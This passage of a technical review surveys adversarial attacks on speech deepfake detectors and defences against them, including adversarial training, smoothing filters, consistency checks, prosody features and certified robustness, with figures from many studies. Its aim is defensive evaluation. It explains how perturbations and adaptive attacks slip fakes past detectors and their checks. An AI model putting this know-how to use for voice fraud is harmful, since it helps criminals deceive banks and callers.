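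The studies of calls did not include optimised perturbations, so they measured only the damage to the detector, not to the perturbation. ASVspoof 5 comes closer to testing both, because the organisers also applied codecs to adversarially filtered speech. But its main results report attacks and codecs separately, so they do not show how well a filter survives each codec. A filter that changes the broad shape of the spectrum is also more likely to survive than thousands of tiny changes to individual samples. The missing test is to perturb the original RTCFake recordings, send them through the same platforms and score them before and after.

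The outcome may also depend on how the attacker delivers the audio. An uploaded clip may undergo only file compression, while a perturbation in a call must still work after all of the call's processing. A caller who knows the platform could simulate its processing when computing the perturbation, though the exact details are usually secret.

### Commercial detectors and real fraud

There is little evidence on commercial detectors. The Speech DF Arena leaderboard includes several, but its test recordings are fixed in advance and contain no perturbations optimised against them. None of the attack studies described so far is known to have targeted a commercial product. *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors with public code, all trained on ASVspoof 2019, on 17 voice generators. These results cannot establish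 how a commercial detector would perform, since it may have a different design and much broader training data.

The best of the eight detectors had an EER of 24% against Matcha-TTS, a recent public synthesiser, and most of the others were close to chance. A fraudster using it might therefore not need a perturbation to fool them.

These studies also document no fraud in which anyone used an adversarial perturbation. Xue and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which fraudsters impersonated a chief executive in a Zoom meeting. Both their papers describe it as a $499,000 fraud, although the headline of the news story they cite says the finance director "nearly" lost the money. Yong and colleagues cite a British energy firm that lost $243,000 to a cloned voice in 2019. The accounts of both cases describe criminals deceiving people and mention no detector, so a perturbation would have served no purpose.

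The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. A successful perturbation makes the detector score the recording as genuine, and a listener may hear nothing unusual. An investigator who later establishes that the voice was fake could still attribute the detector's error to a good synthesiser. To look for a perturbation, the investigator would need the exact audio that the detector scored, because saving the call in a compressed format could remove the perturbation.

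## Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly computes new perturbations against the current version of the detector and trains it to classify the altered recordings correctly. Ordinary training never exposes the detector to such perturbations. Kawa and colleagues applied adversarial training to LCNN, a small image-style detector. The average EER under white-box attack fell from 78.7% to 12.5%, but the EER on clean recordings rose from 2.3% to 8.8%.

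### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss J(θ, x, y) over recordings x with true labels y. Adversarial training replaces each recording with the worst version of it that the budget allows:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E stands for the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. Kayhan and Yan credit this formulation to Madry and colleagues. One training step goes as follows.

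1. Hold the weights fixed and run an attack, such as PGD, on each recording in the batch.
2. Run the perturbed recordings through the network and compute the loss with their original labels.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and update them.

Each training step changes the gradients, so the next step needs new perturbations. No attack is guaranteed to find the perturbation that maximizes the loss, so a detector trained against a weak attack may learn to resist only that attack.

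If the score is a weighted sum, the worst L∞ perturbation shifts it by ε‖w‖₁. In the earlier example, with ε = 0.0005, that shift was 3.2, enough to misclassify recordings that a cue puts on the correct side of the threshold by a margin of 2. Another cue might give a margin of only 1.5, but if the absolute values of its weights add up to 1,000, the score shifts by only 0.5 and the recordings are still classified correctly. Adversarial training favours the second cue, although the first separates clean recordings by a wider margin. This is one reason why the method can make a detector less accurate on clean speech.

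An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. An attack with K steps adds K of each, so training with ten-step PGD takes about eleven times as much computation, or twelve if the developer also trains on the clean version. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* gives much lower estimates for its method, with training time increasing by about 25% for one attack step, 115% for five and 220% for ten. These estimates look too low, since the paper also counts an extra forward and backward pass per attack step. Detection takes no longer after adversarial training.

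### The adaptive training of LCNN

Training a detector against only one attack may leave it vulnerable to others. Kawa and colleagues therefore chose either clean data or one of several attacks at each training step, favoring the attacks that currently caused the highest loss.

Their scheme keeps a list of probabilities, w₀ for clean data and w₁ to w_N for the N attacks. After a step with option i, it updates that option's entry:

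wᵢ ← m·min(lossᵢ, 1) + (1 − m)·wᵢ, with m = 1/5.

The cap of 1 stops a single very high loss from dominating, and m limits how far one step can move the entry. The scheme then rescales the list so it sums to 1 and averages it with fixed shares, one third for clean data and two thirds split equally among the attacks.

With three attacks, the fixed shares are 33% for clean data and 22% for each attack. Suppose the list starts at these values and the first attack produces a loss of 3. The cap reduces this loss to 1, and the attack's entry rises from 0.22 to 0.38. After the list is rescaled and averaged with the fixed shares, the first attack has a probability of 27%, clean data has 31%, and the other two attacks have 21% each. Because of the averaging, the probability of clean data never falls below one sixth.

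Training from scratch did not converge well, so Kawa and colleagues started from the trained LCNN and trained it for ten more epochs. They kept the model from the epoch where the product of the accuracies on clean and attacked data, divided by their average, was highest. This penalises a model that does very well on one attack and badly on another. Without the fixed shares and the gradual update, the training scheme did worse than choosing attacks at random. Restoring the gradual update made it slightly better than random, and the full scheme did best.

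The table gives the retrained LCNN's EER on perturbations computed on LCNN and on two other detectors, at the smallest and largest settings of each attack.

| Attack and setting | Computed on LCNN | Computed on SpecRNet | Computed on RawNet3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.0005 | 9.9% | 14.7% | 9.9% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.001 | 11.4% | 15.6% | 10.9% |
| PGD (L2), ε = 0.1 | 12.5% | 11.6% | 8.8% |
| PGD (L2), ε = 0.2 | 18.7% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
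| FAB, η = 10 | 9.8% | 10.2% | 9.0% |
| FAB, η = 30 | 12.5% | 12.3% | 9.0% |

The improvement under white-box attack is very large, since PGD had raised the original LCNN's EER to at least 95%. The effect on transfer attacks is mixed. The average EER fell from 20.0% to 13.1% for perturbations from SpecRNet but rose from 5.7% to 9.6% for those from RawNet3. It rose because the RawNet3 perturbations had done little harm to the original model, and the retrained model makes more errors in general.

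In the FGSM rows, perturbations computed from SpecRNet's gradients did more damage to LCNN than those computed from its own, although an attacker with LCNN's gradients should do at least as well. This is typical of gradient masking, in which training makes the gradient a poor guide for the attack without removing the damaging perturbations. PGD shows no such pattern, so most of the improvement is probably real. But the highest EER at an inaudible setting is the 14.7% from SpecRNet's perturbations, and a stronger white-box attack might well exceed it. Kawa and colleagues tested the retrained model only with the kinds of attack used in training, and they always ran PGD for ten steps.

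### The price for 10,000 genuine callers

At its equal-error threshold, the original LCNN would reject 227 of 10,000 genuine callers, while the retrained one would reject 882 and also miss more ordinary fakes.

The retrained model misses fewer fakes in total than the original only if more than about 9% of fakes carry a perturbation. This estimate uses the average EERs as rough miss rates, so the original model misses 2.3% of ordinary fakes and 78.7% of perturbed ones, and the retrained model misses 8.8% and 12.5%.

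When the rejected callers are also counted, retraining is worthwhile only at a higher p. Under ASVspoof 5's assumptions about how common and how harmful fakes are, 10,000 genuine callers come with about 526 fakes, and p must be above about 26%. The estimate is rough because each EER has its own threshold, while a bank has to use one threshold for all calls. A bank could also keep the original model until it sees signs of attack, but a successful perturbation may leave none, as discussed earlier.

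### Which way an attack moves the errors

An attack can raise the EER by making fakes look real or by making real speech look fake. Schäfer and Ludwig (2025) looked at the two effects separately in *When Voices Deceive*. They used FGSM, PGD with an L2 budget, and Malafide filters to attack LCNN, SpecRNet, RawNet3 and a detector that combines the self-supervised encoder wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST.

The Malafide filters made LCNN and SpecRNet accept fakes. RawNet3 and the self-supervised detector still caught the fakes but rejected many bona fide recordings that had gone through the filter. These rejections do not help a fraudster, since real callers do not filter their own voices, but they could help someone who wants a genuine recording dismissed as fake. The same increase in EER can therefore be a serious security problem in one detector and a much smaller one in another.

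Schäfer and Ludwig also used adaptive adversarial training, which kept performance on the original data but only partly improved robustness. In the earlier experiment, LCNN gained more robustness but lost some performance on the original data.

### Retraining on a mixture of attacks

Uddin and colleagues retrained four of their twelve detectors on attacked recordings with randomly chosen attack settings. The attacks ranged from pitch shifting and added noise to FGSM and PGD, at the same large budgets (up to 0.2) as in their attack tests. The table shows EERs averaged over five datasets.

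| Detector | Original model, clean speech | Retrained model, attacked speech |
|---|---|---|
| R1 (raw audio) | 21% | 22% |
| R5 (raw audio) | 27% | 34% |
| FFD (spectrogram) | 16% | 17% |
| CORE (spectrogram) | 18% | 19% |

Retraining appears to have almost cancelled the effect of the attacks, since PGD had previously raised the EERs of R1 and R5 to 68% and 91%. However, the results combine all the attacks into one figure per dataset, so the retrained detectors could still perform badly on PGD if they performed well on pitch shifting. The results also do not separate out errors on clean speech, so it is unknown whether retraining made the detectors less accurate on it.

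Some of the results are suspiciously good. On ASVspoof 2021, FFD had an EER of 25% on clean speech before retraining but only 11% on attacked speech afterwards. The retrained detector may be better because varied training data often helps. Or it may have learned to recognise traces left by the attacks. If most of the altered recordings in training were fakes, those traces would reliably indicate a fake until an attacker used a method that left different ones. On ASVspoof 5, where the original detectors were already close to chance, the retrained pairs still had average EERs of 39% for raw audio and 44% for spectrograms.

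Aishy, Wahid and colleagues (2026) report an even stronger defence in *Secure Deepfake Audio Detection with a Soft-Voting Ensemble of PGD-Hardened Heterogeneous Models*. They trained two ResNets and another convolutional network against PGD and averaged their predictions. The ensemble classified 89% of recordings correctly, and PGD succeeded only 0.16% of the time, but the test used the same kind of attack as the training. Such a low success rate is also a reason to check the attack itself, for example by raising the budget until the perturbation drowns out the speech. If PGD still fails then, the problem is in the attack's gradients.

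### Perturbing only the high frequencies

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *I Can Hear You*, tried to avoid losing accuracy on clean speech by limiting which parts of the sound the training perturbs. They had found that good detectors rely heavily on high frequencies. When they filtered out low frequencies, accuracy on fakes dropped sharply only once the filter reached about 6,000 hertz. An attacker can change the high frequencies without much effect on what people hear.

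The F-SAT method splits a recording's spectrogram into magnitude and phase. It runs PGD on the magnitudes between 4,000 and 8,000 hertz and rebuilds the waveform with the original phase. The training loss is the loss on clean recordings plus 0.1 times the loss on perturbed ones. The best perturbation budget was ε = 0.01, measured in spectrogram magnitude.

The detector was RawNet3, the most similar to a TCN of the retrained detectors that these studies identify. Each cell gives the percentage of real recordings, then of fakes, that RawNet3 classified correctly. All rows after the first include random augmentation, such as added noise and filtering.

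| Training | Clean | Waveform attack | Spectrogram attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.1, 84.4 | 97.9, 6.5 | 80.4, 17.9 |
| Random augmentation | 97.6, 97.0 | 74.7, 66.0 | 63.0, 62.4 |
| With waveform adversarial training | 94.7, 83.1 | 87.1, 12.4 | 66.5, 16.5 |
| With F-SAT | 97.5, 98.4 | 90.2, 87.0 | 93.3, 92.8 |

F-SAT made the detector much more robust without clearly worsening its performance on clean speech. It also helped against waveform attacks, even though the training did not include them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because most of the energy in waveform attacks is often at high frequencies.

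The third row is harder to explain. Training RawNet3 against waveform perturbations cut the share of attacked fakes it caught from 66.0% to 12.4%, even though the training was meant to stop this kind of attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that waveform attacks disrupt too many useful features at once. It is at least as likely that the training run failed, since Kawa and colleagues successfully trained LCNN against waveform attacks by starting from an already trained model. The second row is also surprising, because random changes usually give little protection against an attack that follows the gradient. The attacks in this test may have been fairly weak.

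The results for spectrogram attacks also depend on the attack's frequency range. F-SAT's 92.8% detection rate on fakes matches the average over attacks on four ranges. F-SAT caught 97.0% of fakes when the attack used the same range as the training, but 86.3% when the attack could use all frequencies, and an attacker has no reason to stay within the training range.

*Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* applies a similar idea to a detector built on Whisper, a large speech-recognition model. The method, Mel-BAP, runs five steps of PGD directly on the upper bands of the logarithmic mel-spectrogram, with ε = 0.01, and weights the clean and perturbed versions equally in the loss. Used alone, it lowered the clean EER on fakes from unfamiliar commercial generators from 1.19% to 0.91%. Perturbing all bands gave 1.15%, and perturbing only the lower ones gave 1.28%. Training for robustness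 therefore does not always reduce accuracy on clean speech, at least with a large pretrained model and a small perturbation budget.

| Attack on the same test set | Budget | Original detector | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| PGD (L∞) | 0.002 | 11.4% | 3.8% |
| C&W (L2) | 2.0 | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| PGD, 0 to 4,000 hertz only | 0.005 | 22.1% | 7.9% |

The last row reports an adaptive attack, which uses only the frequencies that Mel-BAP left out of training. This test is useful but limited, because an attacker who knows the defence can still use all frequencies, which is at least as strong in principle at the same budget. Both PGD budgets in the table are also smaller than the training budget. The table does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the full method adds a module that selects features of different sizes, and that module alone lowered the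 clean EER as much as Mel-BAP did.

### Separate statistics for perturbed recordings

Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel value z to (z − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the training batch. These statistics can differ between clean and perturbed recordings. If a channel averages 0 on clean speech and 1 on perturbed speech, a batch with equal numbers of each gives μ = 0.5, which is wrong for both.

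In *Toward Improving Synthetic Audio Spoofing Detection Robustness via Meta-learning and Disentangled Training*, Wang and Hansen (2024) avoided this by giving adversarial examples their own normalisation layers while sharing the other weights. They used a variant of RawNet2 and added small perturbations to spoofed training recordings. The final detector had an EER of 0.87% on ASVspoof 2019.

That figure is for clean recordings, and the perturbations were meant to improve detection of unfamiliar fakes. It also reflects a new attention module, a different loss function and a training method for unseen spoofing types. It is therefore evidence that adversarial examples can be used in training an accurate detector, but not that separate statistics protect against attack. At test time, the operator does not know which recordings are perturbed. If the detector uses the clean statistics for every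 recording, it processes perturbed ones with a version of the network that was never trained on perturbations.

### Robustness to noise but not to filters

In the studies so far, the test attacks mostly resembled those in training. Alavi (2026), in *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters*, tested detectors on an attack that differed from those in training. The detectors combined the self-supervised encoder XLS-R with AASIST, so their architecture was very different from a TCN. The test attack was a Malafide filter, newly computed against each trained detector with full access to its weights.

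Alavi compared standard training with three alternatives. The first used random filters. The second used filters chosen to fool the detector, with a cap on their energy. The third used one-step adversarial noise 30 decibels below the speech, or about 0.0016 per sample for speech with an RMS amplitude of 0.05.

| Training | ASVspoof 2019, clean | ASVspoof 2019, attacked | In-the-Wild, clean | In-the-Wild, attacked |
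|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.5% | 14.0% | 11.0% | 37.2% |
| Random filters | 1.6% | 8.7% | 13.2% | 36.7% |
| Worst-case filters | 1.5% | 5.1% | 13.1% | 27.8% |
| Adversarial noise | 1.4% | 6.4% | 11.5% | 44.9% |

On ASVspoof 2019, training against noise worked almost as well as training against filters. On the real-world recordings of In-the-Wild, it left the detector more vulnerable to filters than no adversarial training did. The size of this increase is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 14.3 percentage points. Alavi tried only one untuned version of noise training, and a multi-step version might do better. Even so, a detector that resists small additive perturbations may have no protection against other changes.

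The evidence for worst-case filters is stronger. Alavi fixed the hypothesis and the tests in advance and trained ten copies of each detector. Worst-case filters beat random ones on attacked In-the-Wild recordings in nine of the ten pairs, by 8 points on average. An earlier preregistered comparison, which used a larger energy limit for the worst-case filters and a broader measure of error, did not favour them.

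Two details of the method would be useful elsewhere. Training kept a bank of only eight filters and updated them in the same backward pass as the detector. An epoch took 6.9 minutes, compared with 6.7 for random filters and 4.4 for standard training. Each filter was also applied to both real and fake speech, so the detector could not use signs of filtering to tell them apart.

Changing how the training epoch is selected was much simpler and worked about as well. Alavi usually kept the epoch with the lowest error on familiar spoofing methods. In a smaller study on ASVspoof 5 data, selecting the epoch by performance on unfamiliar methods and under a short attack instead cut the standard detector's attacked EER from 47.4% to 18.3%. With the same selection rule, worst-case filters gave an attacked EER of 19.5%, but their clean EER was 10.5%, compared with 5.1% for the standard detector. The selected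 epochs were much earlier, so some of the vulnerability seems to come from training for too long on a narrow set of fakes. Any test of adversarial training should therefore include a standard detector whose epoch was chosen just as carefully.

### Applying the method to a TCN

None of the retrained detectors is known to be a standard TCN, and two forms of adversarial training gave opposite results on RawNet3. A developer would therefore have to test adversarial training again on a TCN, and several features of a TCN affect how to do that.

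The standard TCN of Bai and colleagues uses weight normalisation, which writes each filter as w = g·v/‖v‖ and learns its size g separately from its direction v. This makes adversarial training simpler because weight normalisation keeps no averages over the data, so clean and perturbed recordings can share a batch without affecting each other's normalisation. If a TCN uses batch normalisation instead, the developer should fix the mean μ and standard deviation σ during the attack at the values the finished detector would use. Otherwise the perturbation of one recording depends on the others in its batch, which no real attacker can control. Channel dropout causes a similar problem because it changes the network at every step of the attack unless the developer switches it off.

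Dilation matters most for training methods that perturb only some frequencies. A dilated filter on a waveform can respond equally to very different frequencies. With a dilation of 32, for example, it has the same gain at 250 hertz as at 4,250. A TCN trained only on perturbations above 4,000 hertz could therefore still be vulnerable below that, so tests should include attacks on the full range. With a spectrogram front end, dilation acts across time slices instead, so limiting the perturbation's frequencies does not limit how it varies from slice to slice.

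The choice of norm also matters because the network is causal. With average pooling, the last samples of a clip have little effect on the score, so PGD with an L2 budget changes them little, while PGD with an L∞ budget changes them as much as any others. Testing with both norms would show whether training on one protects against the other.

An L2 budget of 0.1, spread evenly, allows about 0.0004 per sample over a four-second clip but only 0.00028 over an eight-second one. A developer who doubles the clip length without raising the budget therefore trains against quieter perturbations, and each pass takes twice the computation. Training excerpts shorter than the receptive field cause a different problem. The six-block TCN described earlier has a receptive field of about 2.5 seconds at 10 milliseconds per step. If it trains on two-second excerpts, every output depends partly on padding, and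 the attack cannot perturb the oldest inputs that the network would use in a longer clip.

Model size may limit what adversarial training can achieve. LCNN's clean error almost quadrupled after adversarial training, and Res2TCNGuard, which has fewer than half as many parameters, may have even less capacity to learn robust cues alongside the ones it already uses.

The final test should use PGD with several random starts and more steps than in training, adding steps until the error stops rising. It should also include filters and perturbations made against other detectors. The developer should report missed spoofs and false alarms separately, at a threshold fixed on clean data, and repeat the training several times. In Alavi's experiments, the standard detector's EER under attack on ASVspoof 2019 had a standard deviation of 4.1 points across five training runs, so a single run could make a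 useless defence look effective.

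## Filtering, consistency checks, other features and guarantees

Adversarial training changes the detector's weights. Cleaning each recording before the detector scores it takes less computation and leaves the weights unchanged. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020) tried both defences in *Defense against adversarial attacks on spoofing countermeasures of ASV*. They used two networks that treat the spectrogram as an image, a VGG and an SENet, neither of which is close to a TCN.

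### Smoothing the input

Wu and colleagues perturbed logarithmic spectrograms with ten steps of PGD at ε = 5. In the earlier study by Liu and colleagues, five listeners could not tell recordings perturbed at this budget from the originals. Wu and colleagues then smoothed the perturbed spectrograms with a mean, median or Gaussian filter. A mean filter replaces each value with the average of its neighbourhood, and a median filter replaces it with the middle value. A Gaussian filter takes an average that gives the nearest values more weight. The table gives the VGG's accuracy.

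| Input | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Perturbed | 37.06% | 98.60% |
| Perturbed, median filter | 92.72% | 98.96% |
| Perturbed, mean filter | 93.95% | 99.24% |
| Perturbed, Gaussian filter | 84.39% | 87.22% |

Retraining worked better than any filter. The Gaussian filter made the retrained network much worse, so it must remove evidence the network needs along with the perturbation. Wu and colleagues do not report accuracy on clean filtered recordings, where this loss would be easiest to see. They also don't make clear whether they computed new perturbations against the retrained network. If they reused the old ones, the 98.60% figure measures only resistance to a transfer attack. The test recordings came from the same spoofing algorithms as the training data, which helps explain the near-perfect clean results.

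An averaging filter weakens a perturbation when neighbouring changes have opposite signs and cancel. If nine values each change by 5, up or down at random, their average typically changes by only about 1.7. In the experiment, the attacker did not know about the filter. An attacker who does can compute the gradient through it and change neighbouring values in the same direction, so that averaging leaves the changes at full size.

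A TCN that takes the raw waveform gains even less from a mean filter. The filter is a convolution, so adding it is equivalent to changing the first-layer filters, as with Malafide, and an attacker can treat the combined model as an ordinary TCN. *Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2022), a survey, notes that the defence was tested only against PGD and may do worse against attacks that leave other patterns.

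Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, tested defences against attacks, including ones adapted to each defence, but on speech recognition rather than spoofing detection. They first attacked a classifier of one-second voice commands without using its gradients. Rounding every 16-bit sample to a multiple of 256 cut the attack's success from 84% to 2.1%, while clean accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 89.0%. They then adapted a gradient attack on a transcription system to each defence. It succeeded in at least 98% of cases against rounding, 96% against a median filter and 90% against halving the sampling rate.

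The adapted attacks were louder. On one of the two datasets, the ordinary perturbation was 36 decibels below the speech. The adapted perturbation was 24 decibels below it for the median filter and only 11 for rounding, which is outside the range that Yang and colleagues consider tolerable to listeners. A transformation that fails to stop an attack can therefore still make it audible, which helps when people will hear the clip but not at an automated phone login.

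### Added noise and a check on quiet moments

Adding a little random noise to each recording can also disturb a perturbation. *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems* (Chen, 2022) tested this on a system that checks who is speaking, not whether the speech is live. The attack, FAKEBOB, estimates a gradient using only the system's scores. With perturbations limited to 0.00025 per sample, it succeeded 42% of the time. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 cut this to 7%, while the EER rose only from 6.2% to 6.6%.

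Chen made these perturbations against the system without the noise. FAKEBOB also stops as soon as the score crosses the threshold, so its recordings are only just accepted and a small disturbance can get them rejected. In the earlier example of a score with 64,000 weights of 0.1 or −0.1, this noise typically shifts the score by 0.025, while a white-box perturbation of 0.0005 per sample shifts it by 3.2. The noise in that example would barely affect an attacker who aimed slightly past the threshold, so FAKEBOB's stopping point probably explains much of the drop to 7%.

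The adaptive attacks in Chen's study targeted a different defence, which checks for perturbed recordings. FAKEBOB's perturbation resembles faint hiss across the whole clip, and speech covers it except during pauses. The check finds the moment with the least energy above 7,000 hertz and flags the recording if that energy exceeds a threshold. At perturbation budgets of 0.0005 and above, it missed one of 1,872 perturbed recordings made against one type of verification system. It raised no false alarms on 120 clean recordings.

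Chen then tried two ways around it:

- Lowering the budget to 0.00025 got 93% of perturbed recordings past the check, but this is the weaker attack that succeeded only 42% of the time.
- Leaving the 20 quietest moments untouched kept the attack's success at 87%, and the check missed 60% of the recordings. A new threshold, chosen after seeing the results, reduced the misses to 0.4% with 5.8% false alarms. With 50 moments untouched, both error rates were about a third even after such an adjustment.

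Spoofing detectors could use the same check on uploaded files. It would not work on ordinary phone calls, because a narrow-band line removes everything above 4,000 hertz.

### Comparing part of a recording with the whole

Yang and colleagues also proposed a defence that relies on the order of speech. The system transcribes the first half of a recording, then the whole recording, and compares the two texts over the part they share. For normal speech, the two texts nearly match. If a perturbation was designed to make the whole recording transcribe as a chosen sentence, the first half alone often transcribes as nonsense. The check scored a perturbed recording as more suspicious than a normal one about 93% of the time (an AUC of 0.93).

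When the attacker knew where the cut was and optimised the half and the whole together, the AUC dropped to between 0.52 and 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Choosing the cut at random raised the AUC to about 0.87 against an attacker who also varied the cut. Yang and colleagues concluded that the random version resists adaptive attacks.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke the random version. They were suspicious because the original adaptive attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the size of the perturbation, and any attack should eventually succeed under that condition. Their attack optimised the whole recording and three prefixes (a quarter, a half and three quarters) at once. It produced the chosen sentence and passed the check every time. The largest change to any sample had a median of 46 steps on the 16-bit scale, against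 41 without the defence (about 0.0014 of full scale against 0.00125, or one decibel louder).

A spoofing detector has no transcript to compare, but it could compare the score of the first half with that of the whole. In a causal TCN, the outputs for the first half are the same whether or not the second half follows. Let a and b be the average outputs over the two halves. With average pooling and a linear final layer, the first half scores a and the whole scores (a + b)/2, so the check measures

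a − (a + b)/2 = (a − b)/2.

A perturbation that raises the scores of both halves by the same amount leaves this difference unchanged. An attack that pushes every moment towards "bona fide" may therefore pass without being adapted to the check. Transcription is harder to fool because half the audio has to yield half of the chosen sentence. The score check might be more useful for finding recordings in which only one half is fake. Yang and colleagues did not try their check on the one-second commands because such short clips have little structure over time.

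### Prosody and hidden gradients

A small perturbation cannot move a pause or change the intonation of a sentence, so a detector that measures such properties might be harder to attack. In *Pitch Imperfect*, Warren, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) built one from six measurements taken in short windows: the mean and variation of pitch, the mean and variation of the ratio of harmonic sound to noise, jitter (the variation in length from one vibration of the vocal cords to the next), and shimmer (the variation in loudness). An LSTM then classifies the sequence of measurements as genuine or spoofed.

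The detector's EER on the deepfake part of ASVspoof 2021 was 24.7%, in the middle of the challenge's four baselines. Its reported accuracy was 93%, but 96% of the test recordings are fake, so a detector that called everything fake would score higher.

Warren and colleagues attacked RawNet2, the best baseline, and cut its accuracy to 0.7% with a perturbation budget of 0.005. The same recordings hardly affected the prosody detector. They argue that no gradient-based attack can succeed against it, because its pitch extractor searches for the best path through many candidate pitches and that search has no usable gradient. However, they computed the perturbations on RawNet2, so they tested the prosody detector only against a transfer attack from a very different model.

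Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, give a strong reason to doubt the argument. They examined nine published defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on missing or misleading gradients, then broke six of those completely and one partly. One of their methods runs the real system forwards, but when computing the gradient it replaces the step that lacks one with a smooth approximation. The approximation does not have to be exact, because its errors tend to average out over the attack's many iterations. Against the prosody detector, an attacker could train a small network to predict the six measurements from the waveform and use that network's gradient.

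Some of the six measurements may also be easy to disturb. In a 125 Hz voice with an RMS amplitude of 0.05, changing the waveform by 0.0005 moves a zero crossing by about 9 microseconds. If software timed each vibration from its zero crossing, moving successive crossings in opposite directions would make neighbouring vibrations differ by 36 microseconds, or 0.45% of their length. Jitter in a healthy voice is typically around 1% or less, so this would be a substantial change. Real software compares longer stretches of the wave and would be less affected, but Warren and colleagues found that jitter and shimmer were among the three measurements that most influenced the verdict.

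Attacking the prosody detector directly could settle the dispute. One attack should use the approximate gradient described above, and another should use only the detector's scores, as FAKEBOB does, so that a missing gradient doesn't affect it. Both should start with the budgets at which RawNet2 failed, then use larger ones until they succeed. If the detector still caught most fakes at a budget of 0.005 while both attacks succeeded at larger budgets, the claim of robustness would have real support. Even then, the detector would miss many unperturbed fakes, because its EER is 24.7%.

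Athalye and colleagues list five signs of hidden gradients:

1. A one-step attack beats one with many steps.
2. An attack without access to the model beats one with full access.
3. An attack with no limit on size still fails sometimes.
4. Random search finds perturbations that gradient attacks miss.
5. A larger budget does not increase success.

Two of these signs have already appeared. FGSM perturbations computed on other models did more damage to the retrained LCNN than those computed on the LCNN itself, and RawNet3's EER stayed at 21% under FGSM at every perturbation budget. But a defence that shows none of the signs can still be weak. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that the list does not cover every case, and that defences which inject noise into a network often owe most of their apparent robustness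 to hidden gradients.

### Random choices, several networks and pretrained encoders

A randomised detector gives the attacker a different gradient on every run, so the standard attack averages the gradient over many runs. Tramèr and colleagues did this to an image classifier that discards random pixels and reconstructs the picture. The classifier's accuracy was 35% under an attack that used one random draw per step, and 15% when the attack averaged over 40 draws. A version that also used adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, below the 40% or more that the same network reaches with adversarial training alone. The randomness had apparently also weakened the attack used in training.

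An ensemble averages the scores of several networks, and an attacker can follow the gradient of the average. Suppose three networks have gradients of equal size that point in unrelated directions. The average gradient is then 1/√3 as large as each network's gradient, so the attacker needs an L2 perturbation 1.7 times as large, or about 5 decibels louder. If the gradients point the same way, as they may when the networks share training data, the ensemble gives no protection. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the averaged output of a three-network image ensemble and cut its accuracy to 1.5%. The ensemble's designers had reported 13.5% with a perturbation limit three times as large.

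Aishy and colleagues tested their spoofing-detection ensemble only against the kind of attack used in its training. Large self-supervised encoders have resisted perturbations made using other models better than small networks have. This advantage shrinks when the attacker has full access to the model, as Alavi's filter attack on a detector with such an encoder showed.

### Guarantees

All the defences so far could fail against an attack that nobody has tried. Randomised smoothing instead gives a proof that covers every perturbation up to a certain size. The detector scores many copies of a recording, each with fresh random noise, and returns the most common verdict. If at least a share p of noisy copies would get that verdict, no change with an L2 size below

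R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With p = 0.84, R is about equal to σ. The proof makes no assumptions about the network or its front end, so it would apply to a TCN with or without a logarithm.

Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, applied the method to spoken keywords and environmental sounds, using a two-dimensional convolutional network. With σ = 0.0025 and 10,000 noisy copies per recording, the median radius was 0.008, the largest that can be proven with 10,000 copies at their confidence level. For a typical recording, the network must therefore have classified every copy the same way.

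The guarantee nevertheless covers only tiny perturbations. Park and colleagues scaled their audio to a much higher level than the speech in the earlier examples, and the radius corresponds to a perturbation 84 decibels below a one-second keyword. Kawa and colleagues' smallest L2 budget allows a perturbation about 42 decibels below four seconds of speech at an amplitude of 0.05. Their volunteers could not hear perturbations of this size, yet relative to the speech they are more than 100 times as large as those the guarantee covers. Even with the most noise Park and colleagues tried, the radius corresponded to a perturbation 66 decibels below the keyword.

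More noise gives a larger radius, but a spoofing detector may not work with it. To guarantee the budget of 0.1 with 10,000 copies, σ must be about 0.1/3.2 = 0.031. Speech at an amplitude of 0.05 would then be only 4 decibels above the noise. A person could still follow many of the words, but the faint traces that distinguish a good fake would probably be lost. A million copies would lower the required σ only to about 0.023.

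The guarantee also depends on where the defender adds the noise. Adding it to the waveform gives a guarantee about changes to the waveform, while adding it to a spectrogram covers only changes to spectrogram values, which don't correspond to a fixed size of change in the audio. Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems*, note that the method certifies only L2 perturbations, though it also worked well in their tests with an L∞ budget. An L2 guarantee implies a weak L∞ one. For example, an L2 radius of 0.1 over 64,000 samples covers any change of up to about 0.0004 per sample.

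Limiting the network's gain is another way to prove robustness. If an L2 change of size r can move the score by at most L·r, and the score is a margin m away from the threshold, no change smaller than m/L can reverse the verdict. Pauli and colleagues calculated upper bounds that could be used for L in small one-dimensional convolutional networks, but those networks had no dilation or residual blocks. In the earlier example of a five-block TCN on a waveform with average pooling, L is at most 32/√64,000, or about 0.13, so a score with a margin of 0.02 would withstand any L2 change below about 0.16. It is difficult to train a network with such low gain that still separates real speech from fakes by that margin.

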